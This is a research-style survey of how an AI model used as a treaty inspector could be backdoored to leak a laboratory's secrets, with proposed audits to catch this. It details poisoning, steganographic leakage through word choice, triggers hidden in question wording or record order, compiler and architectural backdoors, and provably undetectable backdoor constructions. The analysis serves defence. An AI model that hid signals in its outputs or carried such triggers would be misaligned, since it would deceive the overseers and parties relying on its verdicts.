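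Crypto AG's own engineers came closest to discovering that its machines were rigged, because they could see the designs and knew what attacks a sound cipher should withstand. Juerg Spoerndli and Mengia Caflisch worked out that they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original. Another engineer, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed the machines that Syria had complained about. The NSA noticed that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages, and Crypto AG's chief executive fired Frutiger in 1977. Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it couldn't break it. Managers found out after the algorithm had gone into 50 machines, which they sold to banks to keep them away from governments.

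Crypto AG's customers had less information. Iran became more suspicious in 1986, after President Reagan publicly described messages from Libya, which used the same machines, but it took no action for six years. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its Western ties. The operation is therefore better evidence about buyers who trust a supplier than about rivals who suspect each other from the start. It is most relevant to the hope for a neutral supplier, because Crypto AG was a private company in a neutral country and its customers could not see who owned it.

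### Leaks that only the designer can read

Crypto AG's method had a drawback for the agencies, because anyone skilled enough to find a flaw could use it too. Young and Yung (1996), in *The Dark Side of “Black-Box” Cryptography*, described a way to avoid this, which they called kleptography. The device contains the designer's public key and uses it to encrypt the user's secret. It then puts the result where an untampered device would put random data, such as in a key or signature. Well-encrypted data look random, so the output seems normal. The designer reads the secret with a private key that was never in the device. An expert who takes the device apart can find the public key and prove that the device leaks, but can't read what it has leaked.

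According to a follow-up paper by Young and Yung, such a device leaks the user's keys to its builder while following its public specification, and nobody else can feasibly tell its output from that of a device without a backdoor.

Public-key encryption could protect the supplier of a backdoored inspector even if an examiner extracts the key from the weights, because the public key would not help the examiner decode the messages. However, a secure public-key message takes hundreds of bits, even if the secret is short. An inspector that rarely raises false alarms would need thousands of yes/no verdicts to send that many bits, but one that writes out its reasons could send them in a few pages at most. Unless the inspection software lets it run code, the model would also have to do the long, exact encryption calculations itself.

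### What a model lacks

Crypto AG's customers sent their secrets in full through the rigged machines, so a single flaw could expose entire messages. An inspector sends only verdicts, so the scale of the Crypto AG operation doesn't show how much an inspector could leak. The missile sensor is a closer match because it reports a yes/no answer, the side that wants the secret supplies it, and a few bits are enough to do harm. An inspector could hide 40 bits in 500 verdicts, enough to identify four silos. Leaked silo numbers go out of date when a truck moves the missile, but a laboratory has no similar way to make a leaked training technique useless to its rival.

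Ciphers and signatures also have exact specifications. A signature is either valid or invalid, and an engineer can compare a cipher machine's output, character by character, with the output of its specified algorithm. That comparison would not have protected a Crypto AG customer whose machine correctly followed a weak algorithm, but the customer's experts could at least have studied the algorithm. A model has no specification that gives the correct verdict for every possible set of training logs.

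For this reason, removing the signer's choice does not work for AI inspectors. The parties can run a model without randomness, so that the same files always produce the same verdict, but if the model is backdoored, that verdict can still be a false alarm. Fixing the output closes the channel in RSA because the only possible signature is also the correct one.

Tang and Yung's *Cliptography* surveys defences against kleptography that redesign the specification without changing the underlying algorithms. The designers of an inspection can similarly restrict which verdicts the model may give, but they cannot specify how it reaches them.

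Anderson describes another precaution, proposed for the seismic sensors meant to monitor a test ban. Each side would suspect the other's equipment of having hidden functions, so under several proposals one side would build a batch of devices and the other would dismantle a sample. Inspectors of a model don't need to sample, because every copy of the weights is identical. But an engineer can recognise a part that should not be in a seismometer, while a hidden function is harder to find in a model because its weights all look much alike.

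## How a supplier can plant a leaking trigger

Developers train a language model first on an enormous collection of text (pre-training) and then on a smaller set of examples of the job it will do (fine-tuning). Engineers then convert it into a form that runs quickly on a particular chip, and some months later a newer version replaces it. A supplier can plant a backdoor at any of these stages, and a rival would have to look in a different place for each one.

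Building the inspector together does not necessarily prevent a backdoor. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a joint project can give one side the chance to place backdoors in shared infrastructure. They still think verification research may be one of the better subjects for rivals to work on together.

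### Poisoned documents in the training data

Much pre-training text comes from the public web, so someone outside the supplier could plant a backdoor there. A state could try to poison a model that a neutral company or an open-weight developer is about to train.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the poisoned documents, gibberish followed a trigger phrase, and the trained models produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The researchers also tried 100 documents, which were too few, and 500. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker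 needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text.

The same pattern held when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger usually didn't produce this behavior, so a tester who tried one would usually notice nothing wrong.

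A supplier that controls all the training data doesn't need to plant so few poisoned documents, unless a rival is going to read the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text. If all the documents were equally long, a rival who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding a poisoned one. A computer search could pick out gibberish, but Souly and colleagues also cite a method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model to respond to particular prompts without including those prompts in the training data.

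Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easier than teaching an inspector to leak, because a leaking inspector has to recognise a fact in a laboratory's files and change its verdict in response. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more poisoned documents, and they did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

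### TrojanStego

Fine-tuning suits a supplier better, because the supplier can show the model exactly what to do with a secret. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who publishes a model for an ordinary task, such as answering company email. Each reply contains a hidden copy of something in the prompt. The attacker only needs to read the replies, and does not have to write or see the prompts.

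The researchers fine-tuned two open eight-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Ministral, on 405,181 examples each. Every example contained a question, a four-letter secret, an instruction never to mention the secret, and a target reply for the model to learn. The target reply looked normal but encoded the secret in its choice of word fragments, with half the vocabulary standing for 0 and half for 1. Four letters take up 32 bits in the usual computer encoding, so the first 32 fragments of a reply could hold the secret.

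When the questions were familiar but the secret was new, a single reply revealed all 32 bits 87% of the time for Llama and 78% for Ministral. Taking a majority vote on each bit over three replies raised these rates to 100% and 97%. On unfamiliar questions, Llama still got 97% of the individual bits right but the whole secret only 56% of the time. Each 32-bit secret was a string of four lowercase letters, and there are only 456,976 such strings, so it carried just under 19 bits of information.

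An inspection would be harder than these tests because the inspector would have to find the secret in thousands of pages. When Meier and colleagues surrounded the secret with a long unrelated text, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71%, where guessing would give 50%. They had not trained the models for this, so a supplier that did could probably recover more of the secret correctly.

The tampering also had visible side effects. Scores on a test of following precise instructions fell by up to 19% for Llama and 55% for Ministral. Readers who knew that some replies came from a tampered model classified about 80% of replies correctly, often because of odd spelling or capital letters. A company that didn't suspect tampering might have missed these signs, but a rival state would be looking for them.

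To catch the tampering as it happens, a rival would have to see the fine-tuning examples and confirm that the supplier used those and no others. A rival with the original model could tell that the supplier had changed the weights, but honest fine-tuning changes them too.

### From free text to a one-word verdict

TrojanStego works because a model can word a reply in many ways, which also lets untampered models leak. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to protect a secret number and then gave them harmless tasks. A small decoding model, trained on each model's output patterns, recovered four-digit numbers 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6. This is probably because a model avoiding one number produces the others slightly too often.

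Models leaked the most when asked for a list of numbers as long as the secret, and almost nothing when given open-ended requests. *Can You Keep a Secret?* likewise found that stories leaked the secret but short pieces such as jokes did not. Ordering a model to be careful may not help. When Opus had a short instruction to keep the number private, the decoder did no better than chance, but when the instruction was long and emphatic, the decoder got 64% of the digits right.

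A one-word verdict has no extra wording in which to hide a secret, so a leak has to replace the correct answer. Malekzadeh and colleagues show this tradeoff in a small artificial example with two unrelated yes/no attributes, each true half the time. A very simple classifier reported the first attribute, and the receiver tried to infer the second from its output. The two accuracies always added up to 150%.

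The same ceiling applies to a bare yes/no verdict from any model, however capable. The verdict can match both attributes when they have the same answer, but only one when they differ, which happens half the time. An inspector that is right 99% of the time can therefore reveal the hidden attribute with an average accuracy of at most 51%. A supplier gets round this by having the model answer honestly almost every time and saving the leak for a verdict that the receiver knows to watch.

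No published experiment appears to have tested a leak through bare yes/no verdicts. Researchers have trained models to give a wrong answer when a trigger appears since at least 2017, and Malekzadeh and colleagues hid information about one attribute in a model's score for another. Nobody seems to have combined these techniques in a language model that reads a thousand pages, recognises a fact it was not asked about and raises a false alarm at the right moment. Existing methods could probably train a model to raise one such alarm. Training it to spread a coded message over 500 verdicts would be much harder, because the model would have to work out its place in the sequence and the correct signal every time.

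### What the trigger could respond to

TrojanStego has no trigger, since the model hides the secret in every reply. A supplier that wants false alarms to stay rare needs one.

The most convenient trigger is a fact in the inspected laboratory's files, such as its use of technique X. The model receives the trigger when the laboratory hands over its records, so the supplier needs no further contact with the inspector. The laboratory can't filter the trigger out because it doesn't know which of its many secrets the supplier chose.

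In the closest published test, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to send a file of credentials to an attacker's server after reading code that contained a particular comment. In 100 comparable cases without the comment, the agents never sent the file. Somebody has to place this kind of trigger, so it would suit an inspected party that had supplied the inspector and wanted to pass the inspection.

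An inspecting party would need a model that reacts to what the code does, whatever names the laboratory's programmers used. A trigger need not be a fixed string, since earlier attacks have used sentence structure and writing style. Recognising an unfamiliar implementation of a training technique is harder, but a model good enough to inspect training code for one forbidden practice could probably recognise another.

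If the trigger is the wording of the question, the inspecting party can choose after delivery what to look for. A question might, for example, say "between January and June" or "from January to June" equally naturally. If it has eight such variants, the choice among them can select one of eight secrets that the supplier taught the model to look for. Both sides approve the question, so the laboratory would see the trigger but have no reason to object. It could defend itself by insisting on its own paraphrase.

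Questions can also extract secrets from untampered models. Fairoze and colleagues got AI personal assistants to reveal a social security number by telling them to encode each digit as a number of exclamation marks. They recovered the first digit in 97% of trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 89% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A laboratory that had to approve the question would reject an instruction like that. With a backdoor, the instruction is already in the weights, so the question can look innocent.

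The inspecting party could also signal through its choice of records to check. If it may examine five training runs in any order, the 120 possible orders can carry nearly seven bits, and the choice of which five adds more. A laboratory that saw only one selection could not tell a signal from an ordinary preference. Picking the records and their order at random, by a method neither side controls, would remove the choice.

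### Changes to the architecture and the software

A supplier can hide a backdoor in a model's architecture, the list of calculations that use its weights, without changing any of the weights.

In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) used a backdoor in a model's architecture to steal other users' data. Servers often process several people's requests together in a batch to make better use of the chip. The researchers added a few operations to the model so that a request beginning with a trigger string always received the answer meant for someone else in the same batch. They could also steal the other person's question by making the model repeat its input, though this was less predictable. At the best setting for each of three models, this method succeeded in 88% to 100% of trials.

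A planted trigger could leak one laboratory's secrets to another if an international body runs one inspector for many laboratories and processes their records in the same batch. Running the inspector on a sealed machine with encrypted memory would not prevent this, because the records would mix inside the machine. Processing each laboratory's records in a separate batch would prevent it, but would be somewhat less efficient.

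Küchler and colleagues also built a defence that can prove a model keeps its users' data separate. It tracks each user's data through the architecture and flags any output that another user's data could influence. Out of 1,680 published model files, it proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269, all accidentally caused by a common method of compressing numbers. The check took less than half an hour even for the most complex models, but it covers only the input sizes tested.

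This kind of proof cannot rule out leaks through an inspector's verdicts, because it detects information flowing where it should not, and information from the laboratory's records is supposed to flow into the verdict. A rival can still study the architecture, which is far shorter than the list of weights. For a well-known model, an engineer can compare the architecture with the published design.

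A supplier could also plant the trigger through the conversion software. Küchler and colleagues describe work by Clifford and colleagues (2024), who hid a backdoor in a compiler, a program that converts a model into instructions for a chip. The compiler could turn a clean model into a malicious one, and testing the converted model's answers would not expose the change. Gao and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can also alter models through the software libraries developers use to build them.

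A rival that examined only the original weights would miss both attacks. To catch them, it would have to convert the model itself, with tools it trusts, and compare the result with what the sealed machine loaded. Remote attestation therefore has to cover the converted program as well as the weights. Küchler and colleagues think the main danger comes from third parties who convert or adapt popular models and upload them again.

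### Updates that collect the laboratory's data

An inspector will need regular updates to understand new training methods. Every update changes the weights, so whatever the two sides established about the old version no longer holds. To notice a backdoor in an update, a rival would need both versions and a record of the training between them. No one appears to have published a test of a leak introduced through an update.

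A related danger arises when the laboratory does the updating, for example if it fine-tunes the inspector on its own logs so that the model can read their format. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered models so that fine-tuning would store individual training examples in the weights. Their mechanism, which they call a data trap, reacts to very few inputs. The first example that activates the trap leaves a copy of itself in the trap's weights. The same weight update switches the trap off, so that later examples do not overwrite the copy.

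The traps captured recognisable training pictures in a vision model and nearly perfect training sentences in BERT, an early language model. The attacker generally needs the fine-tuned weights to read this data. Feng and Tramèr also reconstructed a training picture from a small image classifier without access to its weights, but this took thousands of queries with freely chosen inputs, which no inspection would allow.

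A laboratory could protect itself by never releasing the fine-tuned weights. But the inspecting party has good reason to ask for them, because a laboratory that retrains its own inspector could teach it to give clean verdicts. If the laboratory hands over the weights, the inspecting party may be able to extract the laboratory's logs from them.

Data traps might work poorly in an inspector that only answers yes or no. A trap switches off correctly with probability 1 − 1/C, where C is the number of possible answers. That is 99% with 100 answers but 50% with two, and traps that stay on can ruin the model. A language model may avoid this problem because it picks each word fragment from a vocabulary of many thousands, but Feng and Tramèr tested only models that sort inputs into categories.

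A separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), does cover language models that write text. Its attack reveals only whether a particular item was in the fine-tuning data, not the item's contents, but that could still confirm a rival's guess about a document. The paper recommends that developers publish checksums of their models. These would expose a tampered copy of a clean model, but not a backdoor that the original developer put in.

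### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Further training on data that both sides trust might not remove a backdoor from a suspect inspector. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave after a trigger, for instance by writing code with security holes, and the standard safety training of the time did not remove the behaviour.

Later results vary much more. Researchers who repeated one of the experiments with open Llama models found that the outcome depended on details such as which algorithm had inserted the backdoor. Ordinary safety training mostly removed it from one version and failed on others. Teaching the models to talk like pirates stopped the backdoor in nearly all of them, but it came back after the researchers retrained for normal speech, so the pirate training had apparently suppressed it without erasing it.

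TrojanStego was much more fragile. After about 1,500 ordinary training examples, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 65% and no secret came through whole. After 7,000, the hidden message was no better than random. This may be because the model has to get dozens of word choices right in a row, so a small disturbance spoils the message. Changing one verdict is a simpler response, closer to the single command that Zhan and colleagues taught their coding agents.

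Their backdoor worked 100% of the time at first. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first with 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on successful coding sessions and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. They also tested a strengthened backdoor, which the attacker had prepared for such training without seeing the developer's data. The table shows how often each backdoor still worked.

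| Model size | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning did nearly all the cleaning, and reinforcement learning left the remainder almost unchanged. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a set of programming problems, but the version with the ordinary backdoor solved only 6.7%. A careful rival buyer with access to the original might have noticed this side effect, though it would not have proved that there was a backdoor.

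Replacing the suspect model with a new one trained on its answers is not a safe alternative. Malekzadeh and colleagues found that when a classifier's scores secretly encode a second attribute, a new classifier trained on those scores can learn to encode it too.

Partial cleaning would still help the laboratory by making the signal unreliable. Suppose that a false alarm on a certain verdict means the laboratory uses technique X, and that the backdoor works only 20% of the time after cleaning. If no alarm comes, the rival learns little. But if the rival can repeat the inspection with different files, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of working, the probability of at least one alarm in ten inspections is 89%.

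## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

If further training may not remove a backdoor, a laboratory could examine the inspector and look for one. Cryptographers have proved that for some backdoors such a search will almost certainly fail. Their proofs make claims of three different strengths:

- **Black-box undetectable:** nobody can feasibly find the backdoor by giving the model inputs and reading its answers.
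- **White-box undetectable:** nobody can feasibly find it even with a full copy of the weights.
- **Statistically undetectable:** even an examiner with the weights and unlimited computing power can do little better than guess.

Here, "feasibly" means that the time an examiner needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key. All three claims compare the altered model with one trained honestly by the same method.

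### A signature as the trigger

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor in the model and then, for a fee, tells loan applicants how to change a few minor details of their applications, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model always approves them. The bank's accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor, because applications with those details almost never occur naturally.

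The black-box version of this attack uses a digital signature. The company gives the model an extra component, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model and gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise the model answers as before.

The component contains only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. An examiner would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree, and this is infeasible even for an examiner who has read every weight. But the examiner might notice that a loan model contains a signature checker, which it does not need, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker. They show that some signature checks fit into a network of about four layers, so a large model would not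 need to become any deeper to include one.

The method works on any classifier, and someone who has seen many doctored applications still can't produce a new one. The backdoor can also survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves its weights unchanged. A laboratory that tried to retrain such an inspector would notice that the training had no effect.

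### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues achieved white-box undetectability for a much simpler kind of model, a network with one hidden layer that uses a method called random Fourier features. Its answer to an input x is the sign, plus or minus, of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)).

The trainer draws the g's and b's at random at the start. Training then sets only the w's, which determine how much each cosine counts.

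An honest trainer draws the numbers in each g from a normal distribution. A dishonest one chooses a secret key s, then draws each g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The total therefore changes sign, and so does the answer. This works whatever the w's are, so the dishonest trainer can follow the agreed data and training method exactly.

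Without s, the g's look like ordinary random numbers, even to an examiner who also has the training data and the trainer's record of its random draws. Telling them apart is at least as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers already use lattice problems to protect data against quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for another one-layer network, which stays secret as long as it is hard to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph.

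This kind of backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version lacks. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find the key by subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether the backdoor would survive further training. According to a later paper by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, people without the key can efficiently change the network's answers, and do so more effectively than the key holder can.

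### When unlimited computing power does not help

That paper removes the limit on the examiner's computing power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, consider networks of any depth that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a grid of normally distributed random numbers. This compresses the input to m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes the grid.
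2. The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. A small change in what they receive cannot cause a very large change in the output, and a large change cannot cause a very small one.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels.

The backdoor is a list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1. A dishonest trainer picks z at random and then draws each row of the grid so that multiplying it by z gives almost zero. Adding z to an input therefore barely affects the first layer's output, and the second constraint ensures the same for the final output. The trainer can change every pixel in a picture by adding z, and the network will produce nearly the same result. The training data and every later step are the same as in an honest run, and only the random numbers in the first layer differ.

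An examiner with unlimited computing power could find all such lists but still couldn't tell whether the trainer had started with one of them, because honest networks contain them too. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of +1s and −1s, so many that some will nearly cancel in every row by chance. Nobody knows a feasible way to find one that works as well as z.

The dishonest method leaves a faint statistical trace because it is slightly more likely than the honest one to produce grids with many such lists. The total variation distance measures this difference on a scale from 0, if the two methods produce every possible model with the same probability, to 1, if they never produce the same model. Here it is about √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. If n is a million and m is 100, the distance is about 1%, so an examiner shown a model that is equally likely to be honest or altered would guess correctly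 at most about 50.5% of the time.

One simple test comes close to this limit. The examiner squares every number in the grid and adds up the results. In the same example, the total for an honest grid averages 100 million, and the total for an altered one averages about 100 less. But honest totals typically vary by about 14,000, so the examiner can learn very little from a difference of 100.

Bogdanov and colleagues also measure how much the secret is worth to its holder. They define the strength of a backdoor as

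strength = (smallest gap an outsider can feasibly produce) / (largest gap when the trainer adds z),

where a "gap" is the distance between the network's outputs for two different inputs. A strength above 1 means that the trainer can do something nobody else can. The guaranteed strength grows roughly as 2^(n/m), so compressing the input more makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect.

In a small test with n = 100 and m = 10, adding z changed the first layer's output by only 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Without z, the best of three search algorithms could only reduce the change to 0.03, which is nearly 200 million times larger. However, Bogdanov and colleagues made this backdoor much stronger than the theorem allows, so the guarantee against an unlimited examiner did not apply. They think it is plausible that no feasible test could detect the backdoor, but they have not proved this.

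### Scrambling a whole language model

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to language models by using program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same job but is very hard to understand. The method needs obfuscation strong enough that, if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

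A backdoored program and a clean one do not give the same output for every input, so obfuscation alone is not enough. The construction also uses a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short random seed into a number twice as long that looks random. It works as follows:

1. The supplier picks a secret seed, say 128 bits long, and stores the 256-bit number that it generates in the program.
2. For each input, the program checks whether the input contains a seed that generates the stored number. If it does, a malicious model takes over.
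3. The supplier obfuscates the whole program.

Suppose the stored number were truly random instead. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers but only 2¹²⁸ seeds, so almost certainly no seed would generate it. The check would then never succeed, and the program would behave exactly like a clean one. Its obfuscated version would therefore look clean too. Since nobody can feasibly distinguish a generated number from a truly random one, the version with the real backdoor also looks clean.

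In the language-model version, a single program contains both the honest and malicious models, and the seed is in the prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest hiding the seed in a pattern of typing errors, where a misspelt word means 1 and a correct one means 0. They assume a suitable hiding method exists but do not build one.

They call their constructions "purely theoretical". The supplier would have to convert the model into a circuit of simple logic gates, obfuscate the circuit and turn it back into a network. Bogdanov and colleagues say the known obfuscation methods are far from practical. The proof works only if honest suppliers obfuscate their models too. A company might do that to protect its trade secrets, but two rivals choosing an inspector would have good reason to reject any model that neither could study.

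### The inspector reads the other side's files

In all these constructions, the key holder also changes the input. An inspected party that supplied the inspector could do this by putting a valid signature in its own files, and so receive a clean verdict whatever else the files contain.

This kind of proof applies much less well to a leak. The inspecting party has the key, but the laboratory writes the files, so the inspecting party can hide a trigger only in the question and perhaps in the choice of records. Choosing among eight natural wordings of a question conveys only three bits, and the laboratory could test all eight. A 128-bit seed would need 128 yes-or-no choices, far more than one agreed question is likely to offer.

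The choice of records can carry more information. If the laboratory has 1,000 numbered records and the inspecting party names 13 of them in an order of its choosing, the selection can carry about 129 bits, enough for the whole seed. With the seed, the malicious model could raise a false alarm only if the files show technique X. The laboratory could test the inspector on X any number of times beforehand without seeing anything unusual, because the tests would lack the seed. Selecting the records at random or renumbering them after selection would prevent this.

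Of the constructions here, this one comes closest to a leaking inspector whose backdoor is provably secret, but it depends on obfuscation that nobody can run on a large model. The backdoor also may not stay secret after its first use. The laboratory would have a record of which files set off the alarm and could run them again in a different order. If the alarm disappeared, the laboratory would have reason to be suspicious, though an honest model's verdict might also depend on the order in which it reads the files.

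A supplier could also train the inspector to react to technique X directly, without a key. These theorems don't apply to that backdoor, because undetectability requires the triggering inputs to be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, and code containing X is ordinary data in a laboratory that uses it. A tester who thought of X could write sample files with and without it and compare the inspector's verdicts. The tester might never think of X, but nobody has proved that a search for this backdoor must fail.

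The statistical result is even less like a leak. An inspector leaks a secret only if its verdict changes with the secret, but Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor makes different inputs produce nearly the same output. Their backdoor would be more useful to an inspected party that wanted two different files to look alike.

### Simple networks and large language models

The white-box proofs that don't use obfuscation apply only to networks very different from an inspector. Goldwasser and colleagues' networks have one hidden layer, and Bogdanov and colleagues' have a first layer that training never changes. Developers of large language models normally train all the layers, which would change any random numbers planted at the start. Whether a backdoor could survive that training is an open question.

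The second of Bogdanov and colleagues' constraints excludes even an ordinary image classifier. A network that sorts pictures into ten categories must discard most of the differences between the pictures, so its later layers cannot preserve distances. An inspector that reduces a thousand pages to "compliant" or "not compliant" discards far more. For the same reason, strength means little for a one-word verdict, since anyone can find two sets of files that both get "compliant".

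Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated their backdoor on a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers. Its first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. With those values √(m/n) is about 0.57, which is large enough that an examiner could notice the change. They left calculating the exact distance for future work. They also mention two other 2026 papers on hiding backdoors in more realistic image classifiers, but those methods do not guarantee statistical undetectability.

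The theorems rule out a general test that could examine any model from an untrusted supplier and certify it as clean, but they do not show that a backdoor in a real AI inspector would be impossible to find. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that whoever uses a model from such a supplier has to accept the risk of a backdoor. They suggest reducing that risk, without detecting anything, by drawing the training's random numbers jointly and by adding noise to the inputs to disrupt small planted changes.

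### What Anthropic's lattice results change

The proofs rest on different assumptions about which problems are hard:

| Backdoor | Who cannot detect it | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Anyone limited to queries and feasible computing | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Anyone with the weights and feasible computing | One hidden layer | General lattice problems are hard |
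| Random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Anyone with the weights, with a small margin of error | Deep networks within the three constraints | None for secrecy; hard general lattice problems for strength |
| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Anyone with the weights and feasible computing | Obfuscated networks, including language models | One-way functions and strong obfuscation exist |

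A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The signature backdoor relies on the assumption that such functions exist. Almost all of modern cryptography relies on it too, so the assumption is about as safe as any in the field.

The lattice assumptions came under new scrutiny on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by one of its AI models, that solves certain problems on structured lattices. These lattices have extra algebraic patterns that make encryption faster. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote that two widely used structured problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, can no longer count as hard for quantum computers. For a structured lattice whose pattern has size n, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), far slower than exponential growth.

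The backdoor proofs do not depend on those structured problems. They assume that lattice problems are hard in the worst case, meaning that no feasible method can solve them for every lattice. A fast method for one special family does not contradict this, because the hardest lattices may lie outside that family.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of cryptographers that includes Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 backdoor paper. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results strengthen those systems' foundations. A separate group of recent attacks grew out of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These attacks run on ordinary computers but also target structured lattices.

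The new algorithm could matter to a supplier that built its signature trigger from a structured-lattice scheme, perhaps to save space. Even then, the danger is remote for now. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the speed-up appears only when the algebraic pattern is extremely large, while the standard schemes use fixed sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of two of these standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The supplier could also switch to another scheme, since nearly any digital signature would work.

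A fast method for solving problems on general lattices could let examiners detect the backdoor in random features. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor would stay hidden, because its secrecy does not depend on a hard problem. But the method might let outsiders find lists that work as well as z, and the trainer would then lose its advantage.

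## What mutual audits of the weights can find

A backdoor with a proof of secrecy would need methods that do not yet work on large language models, so a supplier today would probably have to plant something cruder. Examiners might find it, which gives two rivals good reason to study an inspector's weights before either lets it read a file. No published design seems to set out how they would do this together, but an audit that combined existing pieces could go like this:

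1. The supplier hands over everything that affects a verdict: the weights, the architecture, the conversion software, the model's standing instructions and its settings. Both sides compute a hash of the whole package and sign it.
2. Each side receives a copy, or sends a team to examine one in an agreed building.
3. For a fixed period, say three months, each side runs whatever tests it likes without telling the other what they are.
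4. Each side then accepts the package or files an objection. An objection can include an input that makes the model misbehave, so that the other side can try it too.
5. If both accept, the hash goes into the inspection agreement.
6. At every inspection, the sealed machine reports the hash of what it has loaded, and both sides compare it with the one they signed. A mismatch stops the inspection, and any update to the model means a new audit.

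The hash shows only that the machine is running the package both sides examined, so detecting a backdoor depends on the tests. The two sides should run the model without randomness, because neither can check the other's objection if the same input gives different verdicts on different copies.

### Paired tests

The most direct test for a leak uses two sets of files that are identical except for one secret. Suppose the agreed question is again whether a laboratory has trained on chains of thought. A tester writes two versions of the training code, one using technique X and the other using the standard alternative, with no chain-of-thought training in either. An honest inspector should return "compliant" for both. If it returns "not compliant" only for the version with X, something irrelevant to the question has influenced the verdict.

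The laboratory can do this best because it knows its own secrets. It can take its real records, replace one secret at a time and compare the verdicts in private. Testing 1,000 secrets at 20 minutes per verdict would take about two weeks on one machine. Real records also help find a trigger that combines several facts, such as X and a certain type of chip. The files already contain all the true facts, so the alarm sounds at once, and it stops when the tester removes any fact that the trigger needs.

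Paired tests fail when part of the trigger comes from something outside the laboratory's files that the inspecting party chooses later, such as the wording of the question or the order of the records.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Poisoned training examples teach it to agree with the user if the question begins "Quartz ledger:". Without that phrase, it gets about 88% of answers right, the same as before the poisoning. If a tester gave it two questions that differed only in whether the user suggested Lima or Quito, it would normally answer "Lima" to both. The answers would differ only if both questions began with the phrase. Trying every pair of words from a 30,000-word dictionary would mean testing 900 million phrases.

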